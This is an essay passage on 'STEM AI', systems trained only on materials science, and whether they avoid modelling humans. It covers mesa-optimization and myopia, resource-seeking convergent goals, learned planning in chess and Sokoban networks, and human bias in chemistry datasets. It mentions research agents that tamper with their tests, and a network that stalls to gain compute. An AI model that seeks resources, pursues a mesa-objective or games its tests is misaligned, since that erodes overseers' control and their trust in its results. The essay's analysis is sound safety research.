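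Information theory puts a limit on how much such a system can learn about the engineers. Let W be their wishes, T the target they write down and Y the system's output. If the system learns about W only through T, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; T) ≤ log₂ N,

where I measures the information that one quantity gives about another, in bits, and N is the number of targets the engineers could have written. With four numbers and 32 possible settings for each, N is 32⁴, or about a million, and the limit is 20 bits. Three typed letters take up more space than that in an ordinary text file. No amount of skill at chemistry lets the system recover more about the engineers' wishes from the target alone.

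The limit covers only what the system can learn from the target. The condition fails if the training data contains other information about what battery engineers usually want. Revisions also add to the total. Suppose the system proposes a cathode that meets all four numbers but contains thallium. The engineers reject it and specify a maximum toxicity, from which the system can learn something else about them. Fifty additions of 5 bits each would bring the total to 270 bits. This is still very little information, but needing so many additions would also mean that the original target had left out a lot.

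Translation is easiest when the useful task is narrow. In the conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested building systems that are very good at problems a computer could in principle solve by brute force, such as the board game Go, and then using them for science. The search for stable crystals nearly fits this description, because a program could in principle list possible structures up to some size and calculate the energy of each. But Garrabrant did not know how to get from such problems to technology such as reliable brain scanning, and he called writing the specifications "super hard". A request for a cathode is much closer to Go than a request to make electricity affordable everywhere, which involves prices, laws and habits as well as materials.

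Engineers may also want to use a language model to write the search target. The program that searches for crystals could remain confined, since it would still process only numbers, but the combined system would not be confined, because the model setting the target contains detailed information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant's condition rules out this arrangement.

The reply therefore works well against the difficulty of implicit human models and, for narrow tasks, that of specification. It does not address performance competitiveness, because even if engineers can state exactly what they want, a system that has learned from human scientists may still be better at finding it.

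### Evidence that would decide between the sides

Researchers could test whether materials models use traces of human choices in their training data. They could measure a trained network's accuracy on compounds that chemists chose to study and on compounds drawn at random from those that could exist. They could then remove clues to human choices from the training data, retrain the network, and test it again. If accuracy fell only on the compounds that chemists chose, the network had probably been relying on those clues. If accuracy stayed the same on both sets, that would favor confinement.

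Looking inside the network for information about people is harder. One idea discussed under Christiano's essay is to train a second model, the adversary, to extract facts about people from the first model's internal states. But the adversary may learn those facts from its own training, in which case its success wouldn't show that the first model contains them. If researchers limit the adversary's training or computing power to prevent this, the first model may be able to encode the facts in a form the adversary can't extract. A materials test could partly avoid the problem by using narrow facts that the adversary has no other way to learn, such as which compounds one laboratory decided to make last year.

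Researchers could test whether numerical targets are enough by counting how often engineers reject materials that meet all of them. If rejections become rare after a few revisions to the targets, people can translate their purposes into numbers themselves. If engineers keep finding new reasons to reject materials, and a system that also learns from their comments does much better, then specifying targets without a model of humans has a substantial disadvantage in practice.

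A fair comparison of ways to choose experiments would give two autonomous laboratories the same equipment and budget. One would use only measurements and a fixed score, while the other would also learn from chemists' judgments of its reasoning. If the second laboratory did much better and kept its lead, that would support Shah's view that learning from people is the easier route to good scientific reasoning. If the first kept up, developers could leave out feedback on reasoning without losing performance, but they would lose its help in overseeing how the system reasons.

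## The case that skill at hard problems is dangerous without any model of people

An AI system might be dangerous even if developers manage to keep people out of its training data, targets and feedback. Hard technical problems often take many steps, and a system that solves them well may have learned to search for the plan that works best. Computing power, time and equipment help with almost any plan, so a capable system could come into conflict with people over these resources without having learned what people are like.

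### Hubinger's doubts about STEM AI

Hubinger himself thought that the best STEM AIs would probably be malign in the limit, the idealized case in which training has pushed the error as low as it can go. They would have convergent instrumental goals, which are things worth having for nearly any final purpose, and these would set them against humans. For example, a system that aims only to predict superconducting temperatures accurately could do better with more computers, but people are already using them.

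He gave little argument for this beyond a comparison with microscope AI. For microscope AI, he relied on Christiano's reasoning about a perfect predictor that no computer could run, and he noted that the problem might not arise for predictors that people can build. He also thought STEM AI might be safe overall if developers could prevent such optimization, which the absence of human models might make easier.

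Limiting the model to thinking about its sandbox would not be enough, because it could create other models that think about things outside. Suppose a materials AI writes a learning program to schedule experiments and gives it the laboratory's records. The AI has thought only about experiments, but the program may learn from those records which manager approves purchases. Every approach to inner alignment has trouble extending its guarantees to models that the original model creates. Hubinger considered this problem particularly serious for STEM AI.

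He thought developers could either try to prevent all mesa-optimization or make sure that any mesa-optimizer is myopic, meaning it chooses each output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences. A myopic potential outputs its best estimate of the DFT energy, even if another answer would lead to easier questions later.

Preventing all mesa-optimization requires a way to distinguish prediction from optimization. Hubinger doubted that a clear distinction exists, because a model that can predict which action would be best for some agent is probably running an optimization to do so. The same difficulty would arise for a network used to identify the crystal with the lowest energy, since it would probably have to search for the answer.

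### What happens as systems become more capable

In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah said that STEM AI seemed the lower-risk approach for systems somewhat smarter than people. To turn on its developers successfully, an AI would have to predict them, and a STEM AI would know very little about them. He was much more afraid of STEM AI at far higher levels of capability. If such a system had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could then learn about them very quickly and act against them.

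Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on physics-only systems forever, and Shah agreed that nobody needs the most capable system that physics allows. The worry depends on how much capability the job requires. A program could be better than any chemist at finding stable crystals and still be far from the level that frightened Shah. The worry also depends on the system having goals. Shah thought that possibility was reasonable to worry about, but perhaps not to assume.

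Garrabrant's own doubt about the physics-only approach also applies here. He thought people might be unable to follow reasoning that a system learned without them, and he compared such training to running an evolution. When Shah described the problem as a lack of feedback on process, Garrabrant said it might be the larger risk. Inspectors might confirm that a system has no thoughts about people and still not understand the rest of its reasoning, including any plans.

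### Whether scientific ability brings goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further than Shah and expect general scientific ability and the pursuit of goals to arrive together. Bensinger sets out the argument in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, which concerns AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. He expects such an AI to have goals by default, in the minimal sense that its outputs steer the world toward particular outcomes. It could have goals in this sense without being conscious, having a model of itself or keeping the same goal over time.

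One of Bensinger's reasons is that difficult research requires many things to go right in sequence, and steering toward an outcome is a simple way to achieve that. Training may therefore produce this behavior even if nobody intends it. He also points to human history, in which evolution selected our ancestors for solving local problems, such as avoiding poisonous berries and winning allies. This produced general reasoners with goals, who later turned out to be good at science.

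Bensinger's third reason is that a researcher has to ignore nearly every possible question and concentrate on the few that matter. He argues that an AI that is strategic about its own thoughts will be hard to keep from being strategic about the world. Yudkowsky makes the related claim that the methods training finds most easily for problems people want solved will also work on problems people would rather leave unsolved.

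One remedy would be to train the AI to stop thinking whenever it gets close to a dangerous subject. Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that this would be brittle, because subjects are entangled in any realistic domain and nobody knows how to specify which ones are dangerous. If he is right, the behaviorist genie and the transparency checks in STEM AI have the same problem, since both depend on keeping an AI's thoughts away from one subject.

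These arguments rest on reasoning and analogy, and they are weaker for a system confined to materials than for AI in general. Human reasoning evolved among other people, as Bensinger's example of winning allies shows, so it is poor evidence about what training on crystals alone would produce. A chess engine also searches mainly the most promising moves without steering anything outside the game. Open-ended research is less like chess because it involves equipment, budgets and time, but an interatomic potential does no such research, so Bensinger's argument does not cover it.

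### Look-ahead in a chess network

Part of the objection is that training can produce an internal search nobody programmed. Games are useful for testing this because researchers know what planning in them should look like.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. They removed the search program and kept the network, which receives one board position and gives a probability for every legal move. From 900,000 puzzles they selected about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They then ran three tests:

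- They replaced the network's internal activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered board. The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large influence. Disturbing it in one of the middle layers typically lowered the odds of the correct move by as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 percent.
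- They found a connection that carries information from that square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting this one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, greatly reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- They trained a simple probe, a small model that reads information from the network's internal activity, to name the player's next move. It was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of probe managed only 15 percent on an untrained network.

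Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, depending on the position.

A network can contain a working search that does not determine its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identifies 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers found the winning move but the network's final output was a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but later layers overrode it in favor of safer play. Pushing the network's activity away from safe play led it to solve 71.7 percent of the puzzles. A safety inspector could therefore be wrong to assume that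 a search controls the output, or to infer from the output that the network could not have found a better answer.

### Planning in Sokoban

Chess still has an opponent, so a chess network has to represent another player's choices. Sokoban has no opponent, only walls, boxes and targets. The player pushes boxes onto the targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 250 million steps of the game without giving it a simulator to predict the results of moves, which is what "model-free" means. They counted it as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated their consequences and acted on the result. Probes of its internal activity predicted which way it would later push each box far better than probes that saw only the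 board. The network extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer its behavior by altering these internal plans.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a similar network, found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes moved the player in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and training rewarded this. This is a small example of a system gaining a resource because it helps with the task.

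Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the planning happens. They found that 59 channels, which are layers of internal activity laid out like the game board, store the intended routes. Erasing the contents of these channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

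Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts as an agent, and that its objective differs slightly from what its training rewarded. The network loses 0.1 points for each step of the game, so shorter routes score higher. But the activity that selects a route does not record its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because its plans grow a few squares at a time and short routes connect first. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

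The difference is harmless here, and the network can only move around a small grid. Its architecture also repeats the same computation several times before each move, which suits planning. Even so, the result limits how much safety we can expect from confinement. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that tasks without human modeling are *less likely* to produce mesa-optimizers. Sokoban has no people in it, yet by this account training on it produced a mesa-optimizer. Leaving people out of a task may not prevent mesa-optimizers if the task rewards planning.

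### Predicting energies and generating crystals

The reply on behalf of materials AI is that most of its models have nothing to plan. A potential's training score adds up its errors on separate snapshots, and the prediction for one snapshot has no effect on which snapshot comes next. In Sokoban, training instead maximizes

J(θ) = E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)],

where r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. Each action changes the next state, so a move that gains nothing now can lead to a reward later. Planning helps with this score, but a potential's score contains no sequence of actions to plan.

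Potentials also have little room for a long search. *Fine-Tuning Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) notes that all models in the MACE family have only two layers. A theoretical result in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) suggests why depth matters. It describes a way for transformers, the type of network behind language models, to search a graph. With k layers, a transformer can look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is two steps for three layers and nine for six. MACE is not a transformer, so the formula does not apply to it directly.

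A network trained by supervised prediction may still learn to search internally, however. The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to predict the results of an earlier version's search program, and this evidently taught it to look ahead. DFT energies also come from an optimization, over electron densities, and a potential trained on them might learn some compressed version of that procedure. It would then be optimizing the arrangement of electrons in a given crystal, which is very different from seeking resources, and an error in its objective would appear as an error in the energy.

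Generative models come slightly closer to planning. A diffusion model turns random noise into a crystal over many steps, but ordinary training compares each step with a known crystal and does not reward a step for making later ones go well. Looking ahead is more useful for a generator that writes a crystal one symbol at a time, because the elements it lists first limit the structures that can follow, but it is still trained to produce crystals that resemble the data.

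### Reinforcement learning of crystal designs

Resemblance to known crystals is a poor objective for finding new ones, so researchers have begun to train generators on rewards. Instead of the likelihood of the data, training then maximizes

J(θ) = E[R(x)],

where x is a crystal that the generator produces and R(x) is its score, for instance for stability or a target band gap. *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a method called group relative policy optimization. The program generates a group of crystals, scores them and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. If four crystals score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so training favors the last two and discourages the first two. Nobody has to supply an example of a good crystal.

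According to the review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), Chen, Guo and Schwaller treated the steps of a diffusion model as a sequence of decisions and rewarded crystals with the desired properties. Their method, which combines diffusion with reinforcement learning, succeeded more often than either technique alone. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) and *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (2025) also apply rewards to crystal generators. *Riemannian Flow Models with Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) extends the approach to crystals made of molecules.

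The objection is stronger here. The generator takes a series of steps, and the reward depends on where they lead, as in Sokoban. A network that could predict which crystal a half-finished structure would become might score higher. But its actions change only the numbers that describe one imaginary crystal, and the sequence ends when the crystal is complete. If developers fix the number of steps and the computing power, the network can't raise its score by trying to get more of either. The more likely failure is a crystal that scores well because the scoring program misjudges it, and a separate DFT calculation can often catch that error.

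Such a generator could still satisfy a weaker form of Hubinger's myopia condition, in which the system considers how its steps affect the current crystal but not later ones. Hubinger warned that this weaker form may be much harder to verify than myopia about each step.

### Long research projects

A long research project removes most of these limits. The researcher, human or machine, chooses each calculation for what it may reveal, and each result affects the next choice. The project may last for months and need computer time, samples and access to instruments.

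*Discovering physical mechanisms from experiment-simulation mismatches* (2026) describes XDFT, a system that does part of this work. It starts from a disagreement between an experiment and a DFT calculation. One component selects a possible explanation, written on a "hypothesis card" that links a physical claim to a calculation that could test it. Another turns the card into a specific change, such as a modified crystal structure. The system then compares the calculated result with the experiment, using a stated criterion, and the outcome influences which explanations it tries later.

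XDFT searches, but people can read much of that search, including the claim on each card, the calculation and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. In this way it resembles a larger version of the hand-written relaxation routine around a potential. The risk would be greater if developers trained one network on the success of whole projects, as Zhang and colleagues propose for research agents. Training would then reward whatever helps projects succeed, which could include planning far ahead and obtaining more computer time. The arguments of Shah and Bensinger apply most directly to this kind of system. Today's research agents rely on language models, so they also have models of people, and some already tamper with their tests.

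### Looking for search inside materials models

The closest studies of the insides of materials models looked for chemistry, not search. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) used linear probes on the internal activity of a MACE potential to recover the charge on each atom with an R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, and two measures of chemical bonding with an R² of 0.95. The potential had learned about charge and bonding without training on either. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) measured how much information the internal features of four potentials contain. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) used a potential's internal activity to predict when its energies would be unreliable. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied a common interpretability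 tool to language models for chemistry.

The review of crystal generators describes interpretability as underrepresented in that field, although a learned search would be most plausible in generators trained on rewards. Drawing on the Sokoban experiments, researchers could look for one by taking a generator before and after reinforcement learning and training probes to predict the finished crystal from the early steps. Ordinary diffusion training already teaches a network to estimate the finished crystal from a noisy one, so a successful probe would not be enough to show search. The researchers would also have to show that the network represents several possible crystals, compares their expected scores and changes its later steps when someone alters the comparison.

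## Human choices in the data that materials models learn from

A database of crystal structures contains information about people that a single structure does not, because people decided which crystals to make. Supporters of confinement need to know how much of a materials dataset reflects chemists' habits and whether a model gains anything by learning those habits.

### Where the training data come from

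Most of the data go back to experiments. Crystallographers determine a structure, usually with X-rays, and deposit it in a database such as the Cambridge Structural Database. A database's contents depend partly on where people publish. *Bridging Text and Crystal Structures* (2025) reports that over 80 percent of the entries in the Crystallography Open Database come from a small group of journals, mainly in crystallography and chemistry.

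Researchers then use the experimental databases to build databases of DFT calculations. *MC3D* (2025) describes a computational database of experimentally known inorganic compounds. Other databases add hypothetical crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, so even an invented compound is usually based on one that somebody made. The review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* calls the existing databases inherently imbalanced and warns that the imbalance can influence generators trained on them.

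*UniFFBench* (2025) compared interatomic potentials with experimental measurements and found that the potentials predict the lengths of bonds involving oxygen better than the lengths of bonds between less common pairs of elements. It attributed this to the large share of oxides in the training data, which reflects researchers' interest in ceramics, minerals and energy materials.

Failed experiments are mostly missing from the data. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) notes that the literature seldom reports them. *Intuition and failure are valuable ingredients in chemistry*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, gives an estimate of 10 to 100 failed attempts for each new metal–organic framework, a porous crystal of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. Chemists develop about 1,000 of these frameworks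 a year, which implies 10,000 to 100,000 failures annually.

### Habit in the choice of reagents

In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019), Jia, Lynch and colleagues tested whether chemists' choices follow chemistry or habit. They studied metal oxides that form around organic molecules called amines. The Cambridge Structural Database contained 5,010 of these structures, made with 415 amines. The 70 most popular amines, 17 percent of the total, appeared in 79 percent of the structures.

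Jia and colleagues tested whether popular amines cost less or form crystals more easily, which could justify their popularity. They selected 55 commercially available amines, of which 27 were popular and 28 were unpopular or absent from the database, and found no significant difference in cost between the two groups. They then generated ten random recipes for each amine, varying the acidity and the amount of amine, and ran 548 experiments. The students who scored the products did not know which amines were popular. At least one recipe produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 percent) and for 21 of the 28 others (75 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiments gave no evidence that the popular amines work better.

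The researchers also trained models to predict whether a reaction would produce a good crystal. One group of models learned from 467 reactions that chemists had chosen, and the other learned from 370 random ones. The researchers tested both groups on 110 new random reactions with amines that were not in either training set. The best model trained on human choices was right 69 percent of the time, and the best one trained on random reactions was right 79 percent of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 63 percent of the time, because only 41 of the test reactions succeeded. The model trained on human choices identified 46 percent of those successes, and the model trained on random reactions identified 85 percent. In all 23 cases where the two models' predictions differed, the model trained on human choices predicted failure, but 16 of those reactions succeeded.

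The comparison somewhat favors the random data, because the test reactions were random too. The random recipes also reflected some human habit, since Jia and colleagues centered them on values from the literature, including a pH of 8. For two amines in a follow-up test, each model predicted successes that the other did not. There the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 attempts against 12 in 20 for the other model.

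In this case, chemists had run nearly all their reactions at a pH of 8 out of habit. A model trained on those reactions had little evidence about other conditions, which made it worse at chemistry. It could make these mistakes without representing a chemist.

### Recipes mined from papers

Chemists' habits are harder to separate from chemistry when a model predicts recipes. Wenhao Sun took part in a project between 2016 and 2019 that searched more than four million papers for descriptions of how people made inorganic compounds. It collected 31,782 solid-state recipes, in which chemists mix powders and bake them, and 35,675 that use solutions. In *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, Sun and David (2024) explain why chemists learned little from models trained on these recipes.

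The collection is less varied than its size suggests. The solid-state recipes cover only 4,855 distinct combinations of elements, and 91.5 percent of them are for oxides. Chemists know compounds in 532 systems that combine two metals with sulfur, but the collection has recipes for only 13 percent of these systems.

Even where there are many recipes, they tend to be alike. The collection has 237 entries for the family of compounds that includes the superconductor YBCO, made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. About 80 percent of these recipes use barium carbonate as the source of barium, which usually requires many hours of baking, with pauses to regrind the powder. With barium peroxide, the superconductor forms in 25 minutes. Chemists choose the carbonate partly for convenience. They told Sun and David that the peroxide slowly turns into carbonate in air, which makes it difficult to weigh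 out the right amount of barium.

Models trained on the recipes reproduced such choices. Half of one model's predictions were within 100 °C of the baking temperature the chemists had reported. The ingredients' melting points contributed most to temperature predictions. That agrees with an old rule of thumb that solid-state reactions should run above a third to a half of the melting point, but chemists may have picked those temperatures because they knew the rule. Predictions of baking time were weaker, with an R² of about 0.3. Sun and David suggest that these predictions may partly reflect chemists' habit of leaving samples in the oven overnight.

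Another model suggested ingredients, and in 82 percent of cases at least one of its first five suggestions matched the published recipe. A match does not show that the recipe is good, and a model like this would be unlikely to suggest barium peroxide for YBCO.

In all three cases, the quantity to be predicted was a chemist's choice of temperature, time or ingredients. Baking times depend partly on when people go home, so a model could get the best possible score on them only by predicting that as well.

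The most useful recipes were the unusual ones. One research group had trouble making Sr₂FeMoO₆ from three powders at once, so it first made an oxide of strontium and iron and added the molybdenum later. Sun and David worked out why this helped. Three grains of powder rarely touch at one point, so reactions begin between pairs. If strontium and molybdenum react first, that uses 93 percent of the available energy and leaves little to drive the final step. Making the strontium–iron oxide first uses only about a quarter. Sun and his collaborators then used a robotic laboratory to make 35 known oxides both ways, and the method whose intermediate saved more energy for the final step often did better. People found this principle by reading the rare recipes, which a model fitted to the whole collection would have given almost no weight.

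### Predicting matter and predicting scientists

A material enters the literature as a discovery only if it has the property in question and somebody finds out. In probabilities,

P(reported) = P(has the property) × P(somebody tests and reports it, given that it has the property).

The chance of a reported discovery depends on both a compound's properties and scientists' choices about what to test and report. Suppose compound A has a 30 percent chance of being a good thermoelectric, a material that turns heat into electricity, and a 50 percent chance that someone will test and report it if it is. Compound B has a 60 percent chance of being good but only a 5 percent chance that someone will test and report it if it is. A forecaster of discoveries should rank A first, because it has a 15 percent chance of becoming a reported discovery, compared with 3 percent for B. A company that wants a thermoelectric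 should start with B because it is more likely to be a good one.

Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tried to forecast discoveries by modeling scientists. They built a network of papers that links materials, properties and authors. Their program starts from a property and picks a random paper that mentions it. It then picks a material or an author from that paper, moves to another paper with the same material or author, and repeats. Materials that often appear close to the property in these random walks rank highest. The walks imitate how ideas spread. For example, a scientist who has worked with lead titanate is more likely to ask whether it is ferroelectric (has an electric polarization that a voltage can reverse) if a coauthor has studied ferroelectrics.

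Sourati and Evans tested the method on 1.5 million articles about inorganic materials. Using only papers published before 2001, the program ranked about 100,000 compounds for each of three properties: thermoelectric, ferroelectric and photovoltaic. They then counted how many of its top 50 compounds scientists had reported by the end of 2018. On average, its precision was about twice that of an earlier method that used only the words in abstracts. The program could also predict who would make the discoveries. Among the 50 authors it ranked highest, 40 percent published a thermoelectric or ferroelectric discovery one year later, and 20 percent published a photovoltaic one.

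Modeling people accounted for only part of the improvement. When Sourati and Evans made the random walks ignore authors, the method still did substantially better than the word-based method, probably because it also ignored irrelevant words. For photovoltaics, it did about as well without authors as with them. Information about authors helped most when few papers covered a property.

The largest improvement was in a medical test. Within a year, 36 to 38 percent of the drugs the program proposed for COVID-19 entered a clinical trial, compared with 10 percent of those proposed by the method based on words. That is less than four times as many, although the paper's abstract describes an improvement of up to 400 percent. Success in this test also depended on researchers' decisions to start trials, and they can start a trial of a drug that turns out not to work.

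The score for an interatomic potential has no equivalent of the second factor. For property predictors, however, knowing who chose a material can help to predict a measurement if the choice reveals something missing from the model's inputs, or if the model has too little data to learn the chemistry properly. For example, the efficiency of a solar cell depends partly on how a laboratory built it, so a model given only the composition could predict efficiency better by inferring which laboratory made the cell.

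### Steering away from the crowd

Sourati and Evans also used their map of scientists in the opposite way, to find promising materials that people would probably miss. They scored each candidate for scientific plausibility, based on the words in published papers, and for its distance from the scientists who study the property. A number β between −1 and 1 sets the balance between the two scores. Negative values favor the materials that those scientists are most likely to think of, at zero only plausibility counts, and positive values favor materials far from those scientists.

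As β increased, scientists became much less likely to report the proposed materials, and the discoveries they did make usually took longer. To judge the untested proposals, Sourati and Evans used theory, including DFT calculations of the power factor for thermoelectrics. The average theoretical scores did not collapse until β was around 0.4, and for thermoelectrics they rose considerably as the program moved away from materials that scientists were likely to study. Values of β between 0.2 and 0.3 were the most consistently promising. Because these scores are calculated, they suggest that the neglected materials are worth testing but don't show that they work.

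The need for such a tool may grow as AI spreads. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, Evans and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers. They found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that adopting AI shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63 percent.

The program needs the same information about people in both uses, because avoiding the crowd requires data on what other scientists are working on. A confined system could still look for unusual compounds by measuring how far they are from known ones in composition or structure. It would have no information on whether a group was about to make one of them, but that matters only to people who want to avoid duplicating work or to publish first. Sourati and Evans acknowledge that people could use their method as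 a "scoop-machine" to take discoveries from other scientists.

### Whether a trace of habit is a model of an agent

The most direct recent evidence about traces of people in materials data comes from *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioners. Jablonka trained models to guess a paper's authors, journal and year from chemical descriptions of the material. He then trained another model to predict a property of the material from those guesses alone. If that model did as well as one that used the chemical descriptions directly, good performance would not show that either had learned chemistry.

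The first step worked for all five datasets, though with varying success. For a set of light-emitting molecules, the model named the right author about 55 percent of the time among the 1,000 most prolific. The results of the second step were mixed:

| Property | Result using only the guessed authors, journal and year |
|---|---|
| Whether a solar-cell material is in the most efficient 10 percent | 90.0 percent accuracy, against 89.9 for the chemical model |
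| Whether a metal–organic framework is in the most heat-stable 10 percent | 90.1 percent accuracy, against 92.3 for the chemical model |
| Whether a framework survives removal of its solvent | 65.5 percent accuracy, above the baseline but below the chemical model |
| Color of light that a molecule emits | Error between those of the chemical model and of always guessing the average |
| Battery capacity | No better than always guessing the average |

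The two highest accuracies are weak evidence, because when only 10 percent of the materials qualify, a model that always answered "no" would also be right about 90 percent of the time. Jablonka himself notes that the effect shrinks or disappears under other measures. The guessed author also partly describes the chemistry. If one laboratory works only with zirconium, guessing that laboratory is much the same as detecting zirconium. The experiment shows that some datasets contain traces of people that a model could use, although these did not help at all for batteries. It does not show that ordinary property predictors rely on them.

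Such a trace is information about people, not a working model of them. A model that has learned that barium usually comes from barium carbonate knows only how often chemists use that compound. A model of an agent would also represent what the chemist wants and could work out what the chemist would do in a new situation. Suppose a supplier starts selling a barium peroxide that is stable in air. Chemists who care about accurate weighing and short baking times would have a reason to switch. A model that represented those concerns could predict the change, but one that had learned only the frequency would keep predicting carbonate.

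Sourati and Evans's program falls between the two. It is a human model because it predicts which materials people will study, but it is a very thin one. Its predictions would change if two scientists began to collaborate, because that adds a link to its network, but it doesn't represent anyone's reasons for doing anything. Even a model this thin can help one person act against another, since a scientist could use it to scoop others.

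We can infer little from this evidence about much more powerful systems. Jablonka used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and the best models in Jia and colleagues' comparison looked up the most similar past reactions. A large network trained on millions of papers to predict chemists' decisions might learn to represent the chemists' reasons, because that would help it predict their decisions. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that predicting people encourages mesa-optimization would apply to such a network, but would be much weaker for one trained to predict reaction outcomes.

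### Randomized and generated data

Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options for an experiment, ruling out those that are impossible or impractical, and choosing at random from the rest. This requires a lot of laboratory work on reactions that fail. In their random test, 69 of the 110 reactions did not produce a good crystal. People also still decide what counts as impractical. Keeping the data from chemists' past failures takes less work. Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019), in *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, used failed and partly failed attempts to train a model to capture chemists' unwritten guidelines for finding the right conditions. They call these guidelines "chemical intuition", but a model can learn them from the outcomes of experiments, without a record of what chemists prefer.

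Randomization is much easier in a computer. *Lead-free piezoelectric perovskites for arterial-pulse e-skin* (2026) discusses crystals in which several elements can share the same sites in many different arrangements. Researchers normally pick one or a few reasonable arrangements and calculate their properties. An interatomic potential is fast enough to score every distinct arrangement, so researchers don't have to choose.

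The potential also has its own biases. Three widely used potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, were trained mostly on crystals whose atoms were close to their resting positions, and they underestimate energies and forces when atoms are farther away, an error researchers call softening. It arises because the training data came from records of relaxations, which spend most of their steps near the final structure. Softening is a human bias only in the sense that people chose to save those calculations.

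Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, show what can happen when a biased potential is used to generate its own new training data. They wanted to simulate a liquid made of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved cobalt and lithium, very different from the solid crystals on which the original potential, MACE-MP-0b, was trained. In one method, they ran five simulations with the original potential and used DFT to calculate the correct energies and forces for 50 snapshots. In the other, they retrained the potential after each simulation and used the retrained version for the next. Both methods used the same amount of data and simulated time. On a separate test, the original potential's energy error was 21.2 millielectronvolts per atom. The first method reduced it to 10.2 and the second to 5.8. Force errors were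 nearly the same for both methods, but simulations with potentials trained by the first method produced chemical reactions that should not have occurred.

No dataset can include everything. OMol25, a large collection of DFT calculations, has over 83 million molecules of up to 350 atoms, but Wong and Yang point out that a list of possible organic molecules with no more than 17 atoms already runs to 166 billion. Somebody therefore has to choose the elements, the maximum size and the rule for drawing a sample. Those choices can be few and public, and a random rule keeps the sample from reflecting thousands of separate decisions about which compound to make next.

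Researchers also choose the approximation used in DFT, and models trained on the results inherit its errors. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* points out that a model trained on band gaps that are too small can still score well when tested against other DFT results. A 2026 analysis of materials databases, summarized in AlphaGalileo's *From “dark data” to smart labs*, describes a further "idealization bias" in computational databases, which often contain perfect crystals at absolute zero. A model trained on such data could be almost free of chemists' habits and still be wrong about a real sample, which has defects and is above absolute zero.

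## Design targets and manufacturing constraints

Inverse design begins with a statement of what a material should do. When a company asks for a strong magnet that avoids elements with risky supplies, the request involves mines, trade and politics as well as crystals. The program that designs the magnet may still not need a model of people, because engineers can first turn the request into numbers. How well this works depends especially on whether those numbers can stay fixed or somebody has to predict what people will do.

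### How a target steers MatterGen

Microsoft's crystal generator MatterGen is a useful test case because its developers gave it targets that range from stiffness to supply risk. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it on 607,683 stable crystals with up to 20 atoms in the repeating cell. It is a diffusion model, so it learns by repairing crystals that the training program has damaged. The program damages each crystal in three ways:

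- It replaces more and more of the atom types with a blank symbol.
- It shifts the atoms by random amounts. An atom that leaves one side of the cell re-enters on the opposite side, because the crystal repeats.
- It distorts the cell until its shape varies randomly around a cube with the average atomic density of the training data.

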